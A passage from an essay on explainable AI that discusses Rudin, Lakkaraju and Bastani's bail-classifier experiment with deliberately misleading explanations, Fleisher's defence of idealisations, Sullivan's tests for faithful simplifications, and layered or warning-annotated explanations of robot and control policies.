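Rudin proposes banning the deployment of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are. The stronger rule would favour the tree on the power grid, provided the tree's advantage held up outside the small simulation. It would be harder to apply to sepsis, where estimates of a policy's performance are unreliable. The weaker rule seems a sensible minimum in both cases, since it would show how much performance the opaque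 policy is supposed to gain.

### A close match that hid race and gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports an experiment on Rudin's worry about wrong reasons. They deliberately built explanations that closely matched a classifier's outputs but concealed how it worked. The classifier predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants and 37 features.

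Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They made it a readable set of rules so that they could show it to some of the students and find out whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. Forty-one of the students saw either the classifier or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

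| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations could leave out race and gender and still match the classifier because other features are correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in the same way. In their proof, two features always have the same value in the data, so if the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, the outputs never differ.

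The same could happen with a policy. Suppose the delivery robot slows down whenever it sees a yellow warning sign, and in its records every wet floor has a sign and no dry floor does. The explanation "it slows down on wet floors" matches the robot's behaviour in every recorded state, and a ward manager would probably approve of it. But the first time somebody spills water without putting up a sign, the robot drives through it at full speed.

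Ignoring differences in states that the agent never reaches is therefore risky. The robot could encounter a wet floor without a sign if a cleaner forgot to put one out. Such states also show whether the robot responds to the sign or to the wet floor itself.

The experiment had only about ten students in each group, and the people who designed the explanations to appeal to them already knew their objections. The results therefore show that a closely matching explanation can mislead readers, but not how often ordinary methods produce one that does. The difference between 10 percent and 88 percent is still hard to dismiss, especially since the two explanations agreed with the classifier almost equally often.

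### Useful falsehoods in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations against what he calls the rationalization objection. He states the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
2. The explanation doesn't match the original model perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

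Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because it would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It falsely treats the molecules as if they didn't interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

His other main example is a model of vampire bats, which feed blood to bats that have failed to find any. The model treats the sharing as a repeated game between two bats, in which helping benefits a bat because the other may return the favour. It assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are known to be false, but they make it easier to see how sharing could have evolved.

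Fleisher argues that such false assumptions, or idealisations, are useful because they simplify a model, flag factors that make no important difference, and focus attention on one causal pattern among many. He finds all three benefits in LIME, a method that explains a classifier's output by fitting a simple weighted sum to its outputs for similar inputs. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. The weighted sum revealed this fault even though it worked quite differently from the classifier.

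The short mountain-car rule, "push the way the car is moving", has the same three benefits. It replaces three equations with a phrase, it implies that position doesn't matter, and it focuses on how the car builds up speed. On Fleisher's account, people understand something if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causes. One could test whether people understand the rule in this sense by asking them what the car would do if its velocity changed.

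However, the explanation that hid race and gender also had all three features. It was simple, it implied that race made no difference, and it focused on the defendant's record. It even predicted the classifier's outputs well, which Fleisher counts as further evidence of a good model. But its implication about race was false. Fleisher treats the three features only as fallible signs of a good idealisation, and this case shows that they can fail badly when someone wants to deceive.

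Physicists know that the gas law works well at low pressure and high temperature and poorly at high pressure, but people who read a surrogate usually don't know where it is accurate. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree with one another, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that such methods are not mistaken in principle. I think he is right, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular explanation.

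### Telling an idealisation from a deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to provide such a guide. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This put too much blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the gas law distorts something that hardly affects the result under the right conditions, while the nitrogen model distorted what people were arguing about.

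Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation should distort only factors that make no difference to the outcome. She notes that Fleisher doesn't check whether explanation methods actually meet this standard, and proposes three possible tests:

- **Map:** the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination:** the model's output stays the same when one removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
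- **Prob:** one of the other tests succeeds with a probability above a chosen threshold.

The short mountain-car rule fails the map test, as the car's behaviour at low speed shows. To apply the elimination test, one can change the car's position, which the rule ignores. At position −0.5 and a velocity of −0.02, the controller pushes left. At position −0.8 and the same velocity, it scores a right push at 0.500 and a left push at 0.416, so it pushes right. The rule fails this test too, because position affects the controller's choice. Whether the rule passes the prob version of the map test depends on which states count. At position −0.5, with a threshold of 90 percent, it passes if every permitted velocity counts equally and fails if only slow ones count.

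The elimination test would probably also show that the bail explanations are misleading, since changing a defendant's race would change some of the classifier's decisions. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test. She concludes that leading feature-attribution methods often fail as idealisations, partly because the best method in one comparison agreed with the original model only about 85 percent of the time.

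For Sullivan, whether a simplification is acceptable also depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan mainly because of their gender, but would have approved it if they had less debt. "Pay off some of your debt" may be good advice, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan would allow it as long as the bank made clear that it was advice and not an explanation of the decision. Similarly, "the robot keeps left" can be good advice for a visitor even if it doesn't explain why the robot does so.

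A designer could excuse any omission by choosing a convenient purpose afterwards. Sullivan guards against this by requiring designers to justify the kind of idealisation they use, to choose tests that match it, and to check that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. She doesn't set a general threshold for the prob test, but suggests it could suit debugging. Its suitability seems doubtful for policies, because the few states in which a surrogate goes wrong may be the ones the developer needs to examine.

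### Stated limits and layers

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* describes the problem from both sides.

The 2026 paper is about explaining how a system identifies fake reviews. It argues that explanations faithful to a model's internals may be useless to the people given them, while explanations that are easy to understand may have little to do with what the model did. One way to get some of the benefits of both is to give people a simple explanation and say where it fails.

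Sullivan recommends telling users that an explanation is an idealisation. Rudin would stop calling such approximations explanations, and prefers terms like "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either change would make the explanation less misleading, but it would be more useful to give an engineer a rule that states its exceptions, such as "push the way the car is moving, except when it has almost stopped or is high on the left slope", than the short rule with a note that it is simplified.

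The bail experiment suggests that general warnings are weak. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all participants that the explanations showed only correlations, yet most of those who saw the two misleading explanations still trusted the classifier. The warning didn't mention that the classifier used race and gender. When the explanation did, only 10 percent trusted the classifier, so a specific warning might have worked much better.

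To write a specific warning, designers have to find where the explanation fails. They can run the policy and the surrogate on many states and look for patterns in the disagreements. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, found that most of their trees' errors were in crowded areas, so their warning could be "less reliable when several other drones are nearby". This method misses situations nobody has tried, such as a wet floor without a sign. To find those, designers have to deliberately separate inputs that normally occur together.

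Another approach is to provide layers, from a summary to an exact description. For the mountain car, the top layer could be the sentence about rocking back and forth to build up speed. The next layers could be the short rule with its exceptions, then the single condition that compares velocity with position, and finally the three equations. A curious viewer could stop at the summary, while an engineer could go straight to the equations. Coppens and colleagues' hierarchy of rules is already close to this.

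A layered explanation works only if people who stop early don't miss something they need. The delivery robot's summary should therefore mention staircases, even though the robot seldom meets them. If the bottom layer is the only exact description and has thousands of tests, few people will check the summary against it, so the designers have to do that themselves.

Sullivan suggests a related approach, giving people several imperfect explanations that each capture a different aspect of the model. Chemists similarly use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. It may also be harder to manipulate several explanations at once. But somebody has to decide what to do when the explanations conflict, and Sullivan warns that they may overload people, so the approach may suit only engineers who audit models. Anderson and colleagues' experiment supports the concern about overload, since people who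 saw both saliency maps and reward bars made the worst predictions in some situations.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested an interactive alternative by letting six other participants from the same pool explore different explanations of the bail classifier. For example, a participant could ask how it treated defendants of different races and get a separate set of rules for each. Only one of the six (17 percent) trusted the classifier, close to the 9.1 percent among people who saw the classifier itself. If the true rate were 70 percent, as with one of the misleading explanations, a result this low would occur about 1 percent of the time. If the true rate were 50 percent, such a result would occur about 11 percent of the time, so how well the tool works remains quite uncertain.

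The benefit may also have come from seeing race in the rules rather than from asking questions. The participants already knew that race and gender were a concern, whereas a ward manager might never think to ask whether the robot responds to signs or to water. Because the classifier was untrustworthy, a tool that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. A better test would include a trustworthy model and check whether people could tell the two apart. For a policy, researchers could give one group a short rule, another the rule with its exceptions and a third the full set of layers, then ask everyone to predict the agent's actions in ordinary and exceptional states.
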